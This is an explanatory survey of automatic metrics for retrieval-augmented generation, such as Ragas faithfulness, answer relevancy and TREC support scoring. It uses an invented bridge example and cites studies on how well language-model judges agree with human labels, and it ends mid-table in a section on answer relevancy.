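# Automatic metrics for retrieval-augmented generation: faithfulness, answer relevancy, and the problem of models grading themselves

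## Retrieval-augmented generation and the metrics that grade it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Automatic metrics score these systems without requiring a person to read every answer. Many compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer written by a person. A newer and increasingly popular kind uses a second language model, the judge, which receives the question, the passages and the answer and grades one property at a time. How much to trust these grades depends on how often they match human grades and how independent the judge is of the system it grades.

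### From question to answer

RAG fills two gaps that training leaves. A model knows nothing of events after its training ended, and it remembers poorly what its training text mentioned only rarely. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and paired a retriever, which picks the chunks that best match a question, with a generator, which writes the answer. The standard procedure today, as Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) describe it in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, runs like this:

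1. Before any question arrives, software splits the documents into chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers), so that chunks with similar content get similar vectors. The vectors go into an index.
3. The same embedding model turns an incoming question into a vector, and the index returns the *k* chunks whose vectors lie nearest to it.
4. The system pastes those chunks and the question into a prompt.
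5. The generator writes the answer from the prompt.

The chunks that reach the prompt are called the retrieved passages, or the context in many toolkits. Many systems add stages to this process. *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) introduces LadderRAG, a system for answering questions about whole books, in which a small model splits a question into up to three searches. One version also admits at most two passages per chapter, because near-duplicates from a single chapter had been crowding out other passages.

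The retriever may return the wrong passages, or the generator may misuse the right ones, and a single score for the final answer does not distinguish between these errors.

In an invented example, a user asks, "When did the Arlen Bridge open, and who designed it?" The retriever returns one passage, "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. Ingrid Moe designed it." The generator answers, "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. Ingrid Moe designed it, and Moe also designed the city's railway station." The passage supports the date and the bridge's designer but doesn't mention the railway station. The generator may have learned that claim in training or made it up, and a reader can't tell which from the answer.

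### Why word overlap serves long answers poorly

The older way to grade an answer is to compare its wording with a reference answer that a person wrote. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) reviewed 128 heavily cited RAG studies and found that automated scores of this general kind still dominated. Exact match gives credit only when the two texts are identical. BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit for shared words and phrases. In its simplest form, ROUGE-L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, gaps allowed, divided by the number of words in the reference.

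Suppose the reference for the Arlen question is "The bridge opened in 1931 and Ingrid Moe designed it". An answer that copies this sentence but gives the year as 1913 shares nine of its ten words in order and scores 0.9. A correct paraphrase, "Ingrid Moe drew up its plans, and traffic first crossed in 1931", scores 0.2. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), which presents a system that explains software issues, dropped overlap metrics because they gave low scores to valid paraphrases and missed the difference between a file limit of "50MB" and one of "500MB".

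Long answers make the problem worse because there are so many ways to write a good one. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested how easy it is to score well on ROUGE-L, using questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 out of 100, and a random answer to a different question scored 16.2. The RAG system of Lewis and colleagues scored 16.1. Krishna and colleagues' own system, which topped the public leaderboard, scored 24.4. The longest human-written reference answers scored only 21.2, yet people shown both preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. When Krishna and colleagues replaced their system's retrieved passages with random ones, ROUGE-L hardly changed (24.4 to 24.2), and readers had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. The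 generator had been making little use of the retrieved passages.

Those models are old, but the difficulty remains with newer ones. Sumit and colleagues had two 2026 frontier models independently write reference answers to the same questions, and a third model graded both sets highly. ROUGE-L between the two sets was only 0.20. LadderRAG's first version scored 0.16 against them, so even a very good answer could score only slightly higher.

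Word matching is also unreliable for short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L and a language-model judge with human labels on 200 answers to factual questions. Agreement with the human labels was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the judge. The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included cases where the two methods conflicted. In the same study, answers longer than 100 tokens (word pieces) scored below the usual ROUGE pass mark of 0.3 whether or not they were accurate. BERTScore, which compares word vectors instead of matching words, agreed with the judge less than ROUGE did.

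One exception is *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), where ROUGE-L was one of only two automatic measures that tracked the human or the judge's ratings at all. Air traffic control has a standard phraseology, so correct answers there probably look alike. Most RAG questions don't have such standardized answers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends grading faithfulness and helpfulness instead, because there is often no single correct text to compare with.

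### The three quantities in Ragas

Faithfulness became a standard measure for RAG largely through Ragas, an open-source toolkit. According to *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), people building a RAG system usually have no reference answers. Its three metrics are therefore reference-free, needing only the question, the retrieved passages, the answer, and a language model to do the grading.

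*Faithfulness* measures how much of the answer the retrieved passages support. Ragas computes it as the share of the answer's claims that the judge finds supported. *Answer relevancy* (called "answer relevance" in the Ragas paper) measures how well the answer addresses the question. Ragas estimates it by having a model write questions from the answer and comparing them with the original question. *Context relevance* evaluates the retriever and is high when the retrieved passages contain what the question needs and little else.

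To compute context relevance, the judge copies out the sentences that could help answer the question, without changing them. The score is then

context relevance = sentences extracted as needed ÷ all sentences retrieved

Answering the question requires both sentences of the Arlen passage, so the score is 2/2, or 1. If the retriever had also returned three sentences about the bridge's tolls, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. Es and colleagues penalised irrelevant sentences because long prompts cost money and models make worse use of information in the middle of them.

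The formula doesn't detect missing information, though. If the retriever had returned only "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931", the score would still be 1, even though the designer is missing. Later toolkits tend to score relevance and completeness separately. *ragR* (2026), an R package, keeps faithfulness and answer relevance but grades retrieval with two scores. Context precision measures how much of the retrieved text is relevant, and context recall measures whether anything needed is missing. Low context recall then points to the retriever, and low faithfulness to the generator.

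Developers calculate each of these scores for one question at a time, then average them over a test set. The average is only as reliable as the test set. Kim and colleagues give the example of a collection of 100 chunks and a test whose questions all retrieve the same three chunks. Every score could be excellent even though 97% of the collection is untested.

### Faithful, relevant, correct

Es and colleagues call the three quantities "different proxies for correctness". They don't measure correctness itself, because an answer can be faithful, relevant or correct without being either of the other two.

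Suppose the Arlen Bridge really did open in 1931 to Moe's design, is 600 metres long, and carries two tram lines. Suppose too that the retriever returns a second passage, which wrongly gives the length as 900 metres, and that no passage mentions trams.

| Answer to "When did the Arlen Bridge open, and who designed it?" | Faithful | Relevant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Arlen Bridge is 900 metres long." | yes | no | no |
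| "It opened in 1948, and Karl Lund designed it." | no | yes | no |
| "The Arlen Bridge carries two tram lines." | no | no | yes |

The first answer repeats its source accurately, but the source is wrong and the question didn't ask about the length. The second addresses both halves of the question with invented facts. Ragas would still rate it as relevant, since its relevancy score by definition "does not take into account factuality". The third is true, but it is irrelevant to the question and the passages don't support it.

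The original answer, which mentions the railway station, is harder to classify. It addresses the question but then adds a claim that the question didn't ask for. That claim is unfaithful because the passage doesn't mention the station, but it may still be true. Neither a faithfulness score nor any other score based only on the passages can determine whether it is.

Real systems sometimes give correct answers that the retrieved passages don't support. When Lewis and colleagues looked at questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, their system still got 11.8% of them right. Kim and colleagues' claim that a generator cannot make up for information the retriever missed is therefore wrong for general knowledge, though it is roughly right for a company's private files, which no model has seen. A correctness metric would count correct but unsupported answers as successes,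 while a strict faithfulness metric should mark them down. Which metric is more useful depends on whether the user needs to be able to check the answer against a source, as users in law or medicine usually do.

### Measuring agreement with people

A judge's scores are useful only if they resemble those careful people would give. Researchers measure this similarity with several statistics that are easy to confuse, and a value like 0.8 means something different for each.

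*Pairwise accuracy*, the simplest measure, is the share of cases in which a metric gives the higher score to whichever of two answers to the same question people preferred. A metric that matches people's choices in 45 of 50 pairs has a pairwise accuracy of 0.9, while coin-flipping gets 0.5. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) used it to test older metrics on several collections of human preferences. ROUGE scored between 0.43 and 0.58. On the pairs that domain experts had judged, always choosing the longer answer scored 0.68, and the experts agreed with one another at 0.80, so 1.0 is not a realistic target.

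*Pearson correlation* compares two lists of scores and runs from -1 to 1. It is high when the scores rise and fall together along a straight line. Suppose people give four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the judge gives them 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The correlation is 1, even though the judge scores the worst answer far too high. If the judge swaps its scores for the last two answers, the correlation drops to 0.8. Pearson correlation doesn't measure whether the judge is lenient or harsh overall. In the air traffic control work, the human consistently scored higher than the judge, and a correlation alone would not have revealed it.

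*Cohen's kappa* is for labels, such as supported or unsupported. It subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Raw agreement overstates how reliable a judge is when nearly every answer is good. Suppose a person and a judge each label 90 of 100 answers as faithful, and their labels match on 88 of the 100. Two graders who each gave out 90 "faithful" labels at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.33. The correction lowers the score much less when the labels split evenly. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports 95.8% agreement between its judge and human annotators with a kappa of 0.91, which implies chance agreement of about one half. However, the annotators could see the judge's verdict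 before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement.

*Kendall's tau* compares rankings, and it is the natural choice when the aim is to find out which of several systems is best. It looks at every pair of systems and asks whether people and the judge put the two in the same order. If there are no ties,

tau = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs ranked in opposite order)

Five systems make ten pairs. If the judge reverses one pair, tau is 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8. If it reverses 8% of the pairs in a larger set of systems, tau is 0.84. A tau of 0 means the judge reverses half the pairs, as a random ordering would on average.

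It also matters whether a statistic describes single answers or whole systems. Averaging over many answers cancels much of the noise, so statistics for systems are usually higher. In the air traffic control work, ROUGE-L correlated with the judge at 0.51 over single answers and at 0.90 over models. A metric can therefore rank systems well and still be a poor guide to the quality of a single answer.

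Agreement figures from one set of systems may not carry over to another if the evaluation is circular, meaning that it shares parts with the system it evaluates. This happens when the judge is also the model that wrote the answer, as in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which used GPT-4o-mini for both. It also happens when the system uses the judge internally, for example to choose among draft answers before grading.

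## Faithfulness: checking each claim against the retrieved passages

It is hard to judge with a single verdict whether the retrieved passages support an answer, because most flawed answers are partly right. Ragas breaks the answer into claims and checks each one separately. Most later faithfulness metrics do the same but change how the answer is split into claims, what counts as support, or which model does the checking.

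### Two prompts and a division

In the original version, by Es and colleagues, GPT-3.5 does both the splitting and the checking. The first prompt contains the question and the answer, with an instruction to write one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. The second contains the retrieved passages and the whole list of statements. For each statement the judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the passages support it. The score is

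faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The answer about the Arlen Bridge was "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. Ingrid Moe designed it, and Moe also designed the city's railway station." A judge would probably split it like this:

1. The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931. (yes)
2. Ingrid Moe designed the Arlen Bridge. (yes)
3. Ingrid Moe designed the city's railway station. (no)

The retrieved passages support two of the three claims, so the score is 2/3, or 0.67. The list of verdicts is often more useful to a developer than the score because it shows which claim failed.

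Scores for short answers are coarse. An answer with three claims can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so two answers to the same question often tie. In *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the procedure with small open models and tested whether each judge could pick the more faithful of two answers. They report three results for each judge, counting ties as failures, as half-successes and as successes. They also used ordinary code, rather than the model, to count the verdicts.

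### How finely to split

Suppose the judge splits the railway detail into "The city has a railway station" and "Ingrid Moe designed it". The passage supports neither, so the answer scores 2/4, or 0.50. If the judge instead splits the first sentence into "There is a bridge called the Arlen Bridge" and "It opened in 1931", the answer scores 3/4, or 0.75. The score changes with how the judge splits the claims, even though the answer and its one unsupported detail stay the same.

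A faithfulness score therefore depends partly on how the splitter divides sentences into claims. A system that scores 0.75 with one splitter isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.67 with another. Using the same splitter for both systems helps, but writing style still affects the score, because adding well-supported details reduces the effect of an invented one. For example, a medical answer with 19 supported claims and one made-up dose scores 0.95.

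Published examples have the same problem. Ispas and colleagues split "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into separate claims about Spain, Barcelona and the year, so one mistake about the place counts twice. The worked example on the *Faithfulness* page of Ragas' current documentation instead keeps a whole date in one claim. The answer gives Einstein's birthday as 20 March 1879 instead of 14 March. With "born in Germany" as the other claim, it scores 0.5. Separating the day from the year would have raised the score to 0.67.

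There may be no single best claim size. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites Lu and colleagues, who trained a splitter to produce the claims their checker could verify most confidently and found that the best size depends on the checker. It also cites Magomere and colleagues, who improved a fact-checking score by up to 6.24 points by fitting the splitter to the checker. Developers should therefore validate the splitter and checker together. Replacing the judge with a newer model can change the scores even if the RAG system hasn't changed.

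Splitting can also damage a claim. If the judge writes the second Arlen claim as "She designed it", the checker can't tell who designed what, because the Ragas verdict prompt doesn't include the original answer. This seems fairly rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. To prevent such errors, Martin, Walden and colleagues instruct the splitter in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (2025) to write claims that a reader could verify independently.

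An omitted claim is harder to notice. If the splitter leaves out the railway station, the Arlen answer scores 2/2. *DecMetrics* (2025) includes a test for such gaps. It rejoins the claims and uses an entailment model, which estimates how likely one text is to follow from another, to check whether the joined claims support the original text. A low probability suggests that the splitter left something out.

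### What counts as support

Ragas still uses its original formula and passes a claim only if the judge can infer it from the passages. DeepEval, another evaluation toolkit, uses a similar formula but a different rule for passing claims. According to *Faithfulness*, its documentation page for the metric, a claim is truthful "if it does not contradict any facts" in the passages. The Arlen passage doesn't mention a railway station, so it can't contradict the claim about one. Under this rule, all three claims pass and the answer scores 1.

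This difference matters a lot, because details that the passages never mention are a common RAG error. An FAQ answer on the same page gives the opposite rule, that a true claim absent from the passages counts as unfaithful. The lenient rule is probably the real default, because DeepEval has an option, off by default, that stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful, and it would have little purpose if every unsupported claim already failed. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a similar metric, lists three verdicts (supported, contradicted and impossible to verify), and the score depends heavily on how the third is counted.

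DeepEval also has two newer modes that use Jev, a separate model that returns probabilities. In the hybrid mode, a language model extracts the claims, and Jev gives the probability of a yes to one yes-or-no question about each. A claim counts as truthful above 0.65, contradictory below 0.35, and borderline in between. In the other mode, Jev receives the passages and the whole answer rather than separate claims. It estimates whether every claim has support, whether no claim contradicts the passages, and how much of the answer the passages support. The score is the average of these three estimates, with the first counted twice. For the Arlen answer, ideal estimates would be 0, 1 and about 0.67, for a score of (2 × 0 + 1 + 0.67) ÷ 4, or 0.42.

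| Metric and setting | Effect of the railway claim | Arlen score |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | fails, because the passage doesn't support it | 0.67 |
| DeepEval, default | passes, because the passage doesn't contradict it | 1.00 |
| DeepEval, ambiguous claims penalised | fails, if the judge calls it ambiguous | 0.67 |
| DeepEval, Jev alone | fails the double-weighted question | 0.42 |

DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, so changing the mode alone could turn this answer from a pass into a failure.

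Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) apply a stricter rule in *RAGVUE*. A single prompt splits the answer into claims and labels them, names and dates must match the passages exactly, and a partly supported claim counts as unsupported. On 100 synthetic answers, their metric averaged 0.40 and Ragas averaged 0.52. They attribute some of Ragas's high scores to its checking only for direct contradictions, but the published Ragas prompt doesn't do that. Checking only for contradictions is closer to DeepEval's default. The gap between the averages shows that RAGVUE is stricter, but not that it is more accurate.

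### One passage at a time or all together

Ragas puts all the passages into one prompt. The alternative is to check a claim against each passage separately and accept it if any of them supports it. When Martin and colleagues adapted Ragas to long documents and videos, they checked the sources one by one because several wouldn't fit in one prompt.

Checking a claim against each passage separately misses inferences that need more than one passage. If one passage is "The Arlen Bridge was Ingrid Moe's first commission" and another is "Moe's first commission opened in 1931", together they support the claim that the bridge opened in 1931. Neither passage supports it alone, so a checker that handles them separately will mark the claim as unsupported. ALCE, an earlier set of metrics that Martin and colleagues describe, avoids this by joining all the passages that a sentence cites and checking the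 sentence against the combined text. It then removes the passages one at a time to find citations that contribute nothing.

Joint checks make the prompt longer, which could distract the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) measured this effect on public datasets with known errors, changing what the judge received but keeping the judge the same. Hiding the right source among two, five or ten irrelevant documents lowered the judge's recall, the share of real errors it found, by only 2 to 5 percentage points.

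The judge caught nearly as many errors when it saw only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues gave it the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. Recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 for the full source, and false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. In a separate test with the full source, numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to give a citation for each error it reported cut false alarms to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a percentage point.

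These results suggest a compromise between the two approaches, in which the metric picks the most relevant sentences from all the passages and checks the claim against them together. This method could still fail on inferences that take several steps, because the sentence linking two facts may not resemble the claim. In the Arlen example, the sentence about Moe's first commission doesn't mention the bridge.

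### Grading whole sentences at TREC

TREC, the US government's series of text retrieval evaluations, avoids splitting altogether. Its RAG track requires systems to write answers in which each sentence cites the passages behind it. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe how human assessors and GPT-4o graded each sentence against a passage it cited. Full support earns a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A sentence without a citation automatically counts as having no support. The weights go into two scores:

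weighted precision = sum of the weights ÷ number of citations judged

weighted recall = sum of the weights ÷ number of sentences

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first sentence's citation partly supports it, the second's fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.75, and weighted recall is (0.5 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.50. Both scores fall when citations don't fully support their sentences, but only recall falls when sentences have no citations. One 2024 entry scored 0.698 on precision and 0.445 on recall, so roughly a third of its sentences probably cited nothing.

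A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but TREC only had the budget to judge the first. The two scores are therefore identical for any answer that has a citation in every sentence. A sentence that combines facts from two passages is unlikely to get full credit, since the assessor compares it with only one of them. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept the formulas and the first-passage rule for the following year but used a different automatic judge, GPT-OSS 120B.

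Sentence grading means scores don't depend on a splitter, but it is less precise. The second sentence of the Arlen answer gets 0.5 for one good claim and one bad one, and a sentence with nine good claims and one bad one would get the same score. Martin and colleagues object more strongly to metrics that give no partial credit, because these metrics penalize natural sentences containing several claims and favor strings of short ones.

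Long sentences are also harder to judge accurately. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes overlooked information at the end of a sentence and rated the whole sentence fully supported. It also rated sentences partially supported when they shared only a theme with the passage. The human assessors erred in the other direction, missing supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Splitting answers into short claims should reduce the first of these errors, which is a good reason to do it even though the resulting denominators are arbitrary.

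### What the judge needs in its prompt

A judge needs the retrieved passages to check faithfulness, but many general-purpose judges receive only the question and the answer. Kumar and colleagues tested how much worse three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) perform without the passages. They used two collections with human labels. In RAGTruth, annotators marked the erroneous stretches of text in answers from RAG systems. LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim.

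| Test | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth (300 answers), F1 | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| LLM-AggreFact (1,100 claims), balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |

F1 is high only when a judge finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Access to the source mattered much more than the choice of judge. Without it, all three judges scored little better than 0.5 on LLM-AggreFact, although list prices for the most expensive were 10 to 17 times those of the cheapest.

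How much the source helps on RAGTruth depends on how the researchers match the errors a judge reports to the marked errors. On a larger sample, with a second model doing the matching, the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When a match only required the judge to quote the erroneous text, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. A judge without the source flags so much text that it quotes most of the errors by chance. The LLM-AggreFact result is more trustworthy because it compares each verdict directly with a human label and needs no matching.

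A judge can do worse with the wrong source than with none. Kumar and colleagues replaced the true source with one from another question in RAGTruth. The judge raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with the wrong source, and 7.5 with the true one. The wrong source also raised recall from 0.607 to 0.761, apparently because the judge flagged more text overall.

Adding a reference answer lowered the judge's balanced accuracy on news summaries, from 0.769 with the original article alone to 0.618 with the article and a correct summary written by a person. The judge seems to have treated faithful sentences as errors when the human summary didn't cover the same facts. The reference did help on questions with a single right answer, but faithfulness metrics for long RAG answers should leave reference answers out of the verdict prompt, even when developers have them.

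The judge's instructions also affect false alarms. In a test on 166 RAGTruth answers, giving the judge the source accounted for the entire gain in recall, while telling it exactly which kinds of defect to report removed the most false alarms, about 3.6 per error-free answer. Including the question improved neither recall nor false alarms. The splitter still needs the question, though, because a one-word answer is meaningless on its own.

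### How many unsupported claims judges catch

Even with the source, these judges made many mistakes. On RAGTruth, they flagged between 25% and 57% of the text in answers that contained no marked error. On LLM-AggreFact, the false alarm rate on supported claims fell from 43% without the document to 15% with it. Balanced accuracy with the document was about 0.78, which implies that the judge missed roughly 29% of the unsupported claims.

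Errors of this size distort the faithfulness score, which becomes

measured score = true score × 0.85 + (1 − true score) × 0.29

If the passages really support 90% of a system's claims, the measured score is 0.79. If they support 60%, it is 0.63. A true difference of 30 points between two systems therefore shrinks to about 17. The systems are still ranked correctly if the judge makes the same kinds of error on both, but neither score is a good estimate of the share of claims that the passages support.

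A newer judge may do better, though the three that Kumar and colleagues tested scored within 0.02 of one another when given the document. Part of the shortfall may also come from the human labels. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four collections of summaries, including two drawn from LLM-AggreFact. They suspected that annotators, who give each summary a single label, accept summaries that are mostly right.

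To test this, they had five open models judge every sentence, then compared two ways of combining each model's verdicts into one score. The minimum is 0 if any sentence fails, as the strict definition requires, while the mean gives partial credit. Human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges on two of the four collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

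Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in one part of LLM-AggreFact and 40% in the other. A person checked samples of the flagged sentences against their sources and found that 10 of 13 in the first part and 22 of 28 in the second were unsupported. A checker that correctly flags such errors loses points on the benchmark because the summaries are labelled faithful.

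Their own sentence-level labels make the judges look somewhat better. On 492 sentences from 100 summaries, Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five judges, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. These are raw error rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the balanced accuracies above, but they suggest that benchmarks with one label per summary understate how well good judges work.

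The same study complicates the choice between averaging over claims and requiring every claim to be supported. Because Ragas averages, its scores may agree well with people who also tolerate small errors. Users who can't tolerate a single invented claim need the lowest claim score instead of the average. DeepEval has a strict mode that turns any score below 1 into 0, but the Arlen answer would still pass under the default rule.

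### Trained checkers

An entailment model or a small model trained for fact-checking can estimate whether a passage supports a claim at much lower cost than a large language model. Ragas can use HHEM-2.1-Open, a free classifier from Vectara, to check the claims, but it still needs a language model to split the answer into claims first.

Checkers that use little compute can give wrong answers with high confidence. Kumar and colleagues used an ordinary entailment model to compare claims with source text in RAGTruth, and it found 64% of the errors. The median probability it gave that a claim followed from the source was 0.986 for claims with a marked error and 0.995 for clean claims, so no sensible threshold could separate the two groups.

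The same model did far better as part of a larger method. Kumar and colleagues built a graph that linked each claim to the source sentences that supported or contradicted it, then looked for patterns that indicated an error. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method found 92.7% of the errors and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, while the language-model judge found 91.5% and raised 7.5. The graph method also identified the evidence behind every flag, which makes the flags easier to check.

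It performed poorly when answers paraphrased their sources. On a set of 200 pairs of summaries, it flagged 96% of the flawed summaries and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. On LLM-AggreFact it scored 0.621. MiniCheck-FT5, a small model trained for fact-checking, has a published score of 0.750, not far below the language-model judges' 0.775 to 0.795. The comparison is rough because Kumar and colleagues used only a sample of the benchmark, but it suggests that specialised training matters more than size.

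Martin and colleagues' results are also a reason to test a checker before using it. They tested how accurately models with 3 to 27 billion parameters decide whether a source supports a claim. Accuracy on text ranged from 50.9% to 73.3%, and the largest model scored highest. A checker that works well on one kind of source may work poorly on another. CLUE, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 63.9% on text and 89.8% on audio.

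### Answers that make no claims

The faithfulness formula has no good way to score "I couldn't find that in the documents", which is often the best answer. If the splitter extracts no claims, the formula divides zero by zero. GitHub user aldrinjenson (2024), in *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*, reported that Ragas 0.1.3 sometimes returned "not a number" for questions the documents didn't cover, and this division is a likely cause.

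How developers handle these cases can change a system's average score more than improving the generator. Suppose a system refuses 40 of 100 questions and averages 0.90 on the rest. Its overall score is 0.90 if refusals are excluded, 0.94 if each counts as 1, and 0.54 if each counts as 0. With the first two methods, a system can raise its score by refusing difficult questions, while the third lowers its score even when it is right to refuse. Reporting the share of refusals separately avoids the problem.

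A refusal can also be wrong. Kumar and colleagues describe a RAGTruth answer to a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system replied that it couldn't determine the cost from the passages, but one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Human annotators marked the reply as an error. Without the passages, a judge found no error in three attempts, but it flagged the answer when given them. The reply makes a claim about what the passages lack, which a splitter that extracts only facts about houses would miss. To check that claim, the judge needs all the passages, not just the ones that resemble the answer.

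### Faithful to the wrong passage

The answer that gave the Arlen Bridge's length as 900 metres was faithful to a mistaken passage. If another passage gave the correct length of 600 metres, a judge using the Ragas rule could accept either figure, because a passage supports each one. A judge using DeepEval's rule could reject both, because each contradicts a passage.

Generators do follow bad passages. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested two models on 500 questions with known answers. With the right background text, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.6% correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 94.8%. When the background text was a plausible false answer, accuracy fell to 35.8% for Llama and 32.8% for Claude. Claude had answered 44.6% correctly with no text, so the false text made it less accurate than relying on memory alone. Where a model copied the false answer, a faithfulness metric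 would have scored it as faithful. Developers can find such errors only by comparing answers with independent references or by checking the documents themselves.

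## Answer relevancy and coverage of the question

A faithful answer is still useless if it doesn't address the question. Answer relevancy metrics can reveal this, but they are better at detecting irrelevant text than missing text. Metrics that count required facts can detect omissions, but someone must first decide which facts an answer needs.

### Working backwards from the answer

The method that Es and colleagues introduced with Ragas is indirect. The judge receives only the answer and writes a question that it could be answering. It does this several times, three by default in the current version, according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the documentation page for the metric. An embedding model turns the original question and each generated question into vectors. Ragas then compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the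 same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is the average:

answer relevancy = sum of the similarities to the original question ÷ number of generated questions

The idea is that if an answer addresses the question, a reader should be able to reconstruct the question from the answer alone.

The user asked, "When did the Arlen Bridge open, and who designed it?" and the answer gave the year, the designer and the detail about the railway station. From that answer, a judge might write these questions (the similarities are illustrative):

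1. "When did the Arlen Bridge open, and who was its designer?" (0.92)
2. "Who designed the Arlen Bridge?" (0.88)
3. "What else did the designer of the Arlen Bridge design?" (0.78)

The score is (0.92 + 0.88 + 0.78) ÷ 3, or 0.86. The third question lowers the score because it is about the railway station, which the user didn't ask about. This is how the metric penalises redundant information.

If the answer gave the year as 1913 instead of 1931, the judge would probably write the same three questions, since "When did the Arlen Bridge open?" fits either year. The score would barely change. It might shift slightly if a generated question included the year, but a wrong year wouldn't consistently raise or lower it.

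### Why incomplete answers can score well

Es and colleagues also meant the metric to penalise incomplete answers. The Ragas documentation illustrates this with the question of where France is and what its capital is. Given the answer "France is in western Europe", the judge writes three questions about France's location and none about its capital. The documentation labels this answer low-relevance but doesn't give its score.

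The score may not be very low. A question about where France is shares its subject and half its content with the original, so the two vectors are likely to be close. In the Arlen case, "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931" would produce three versions of "When did the Arlen Bridge open?" If each had a similarity of 0.87 to the original question, the incomplete answer would score 0.87, higher than the complete answer's 0.86. Mentioning the station would lower the score more than leaving out the designer.

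Very short answers have the opposite problem. "1931, Ingrid Moe" answers both halves of the question but doesn't mention a bridge. A judge that sees only the answer might generate the question "What did Ingrid Moe do in 1931?", and a good answer would get a poor score. A developer could raise the score just by prompting the generator to repeat the question's wording in every answer.

Even complete, full-sentence answers lose points. In the documentation's worked example, the question is "When was the first super bowl?" and the answer gives the date in one sentence, with nothing missing or superfluous. It scores 0.917, so the lost 0.083 must come from differences in wording between the generated questions and the original.

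Rewording can also change what a question means. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy*, a worked example from a genetics database, starts from an answer naming air pollution as the most cited environmental factor in the onset of asthma. One generated question correctly asks for the most cited factor, but another asks for the leading environmental cause. The factor cited most often isn't necessarily the one that causes the most asthma, yet an embedding model could easily place the two questions close together.

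### What the telecom study found

Ragas normally reports only the final score. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) modified it to save every intermediate output, because its scores had conflicted with experts' scores. They tested it on 715 questions about mobile-network standards, giving the generator one retrieved passage per question. Some of the questions Ragas generated from the answers were trivial paraphrases, and others were wrong. Trivial paraphrases may be harmless, since a question generated from a direct answer should resemble the original, but a wrong question lowers the answer's score even though the answer may be fine.

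Their larger objection was to cosine similarity itself. The table below gives their average scores for four embedding models, with the same generator throughout. Factual correctness compares the answer's statements with an expert's reference answer.

| Embedding model | Relevancy, right passage | Relevancy, wrong passage | Factual correctness, right passage | Factual correctness, wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
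| bge-large | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
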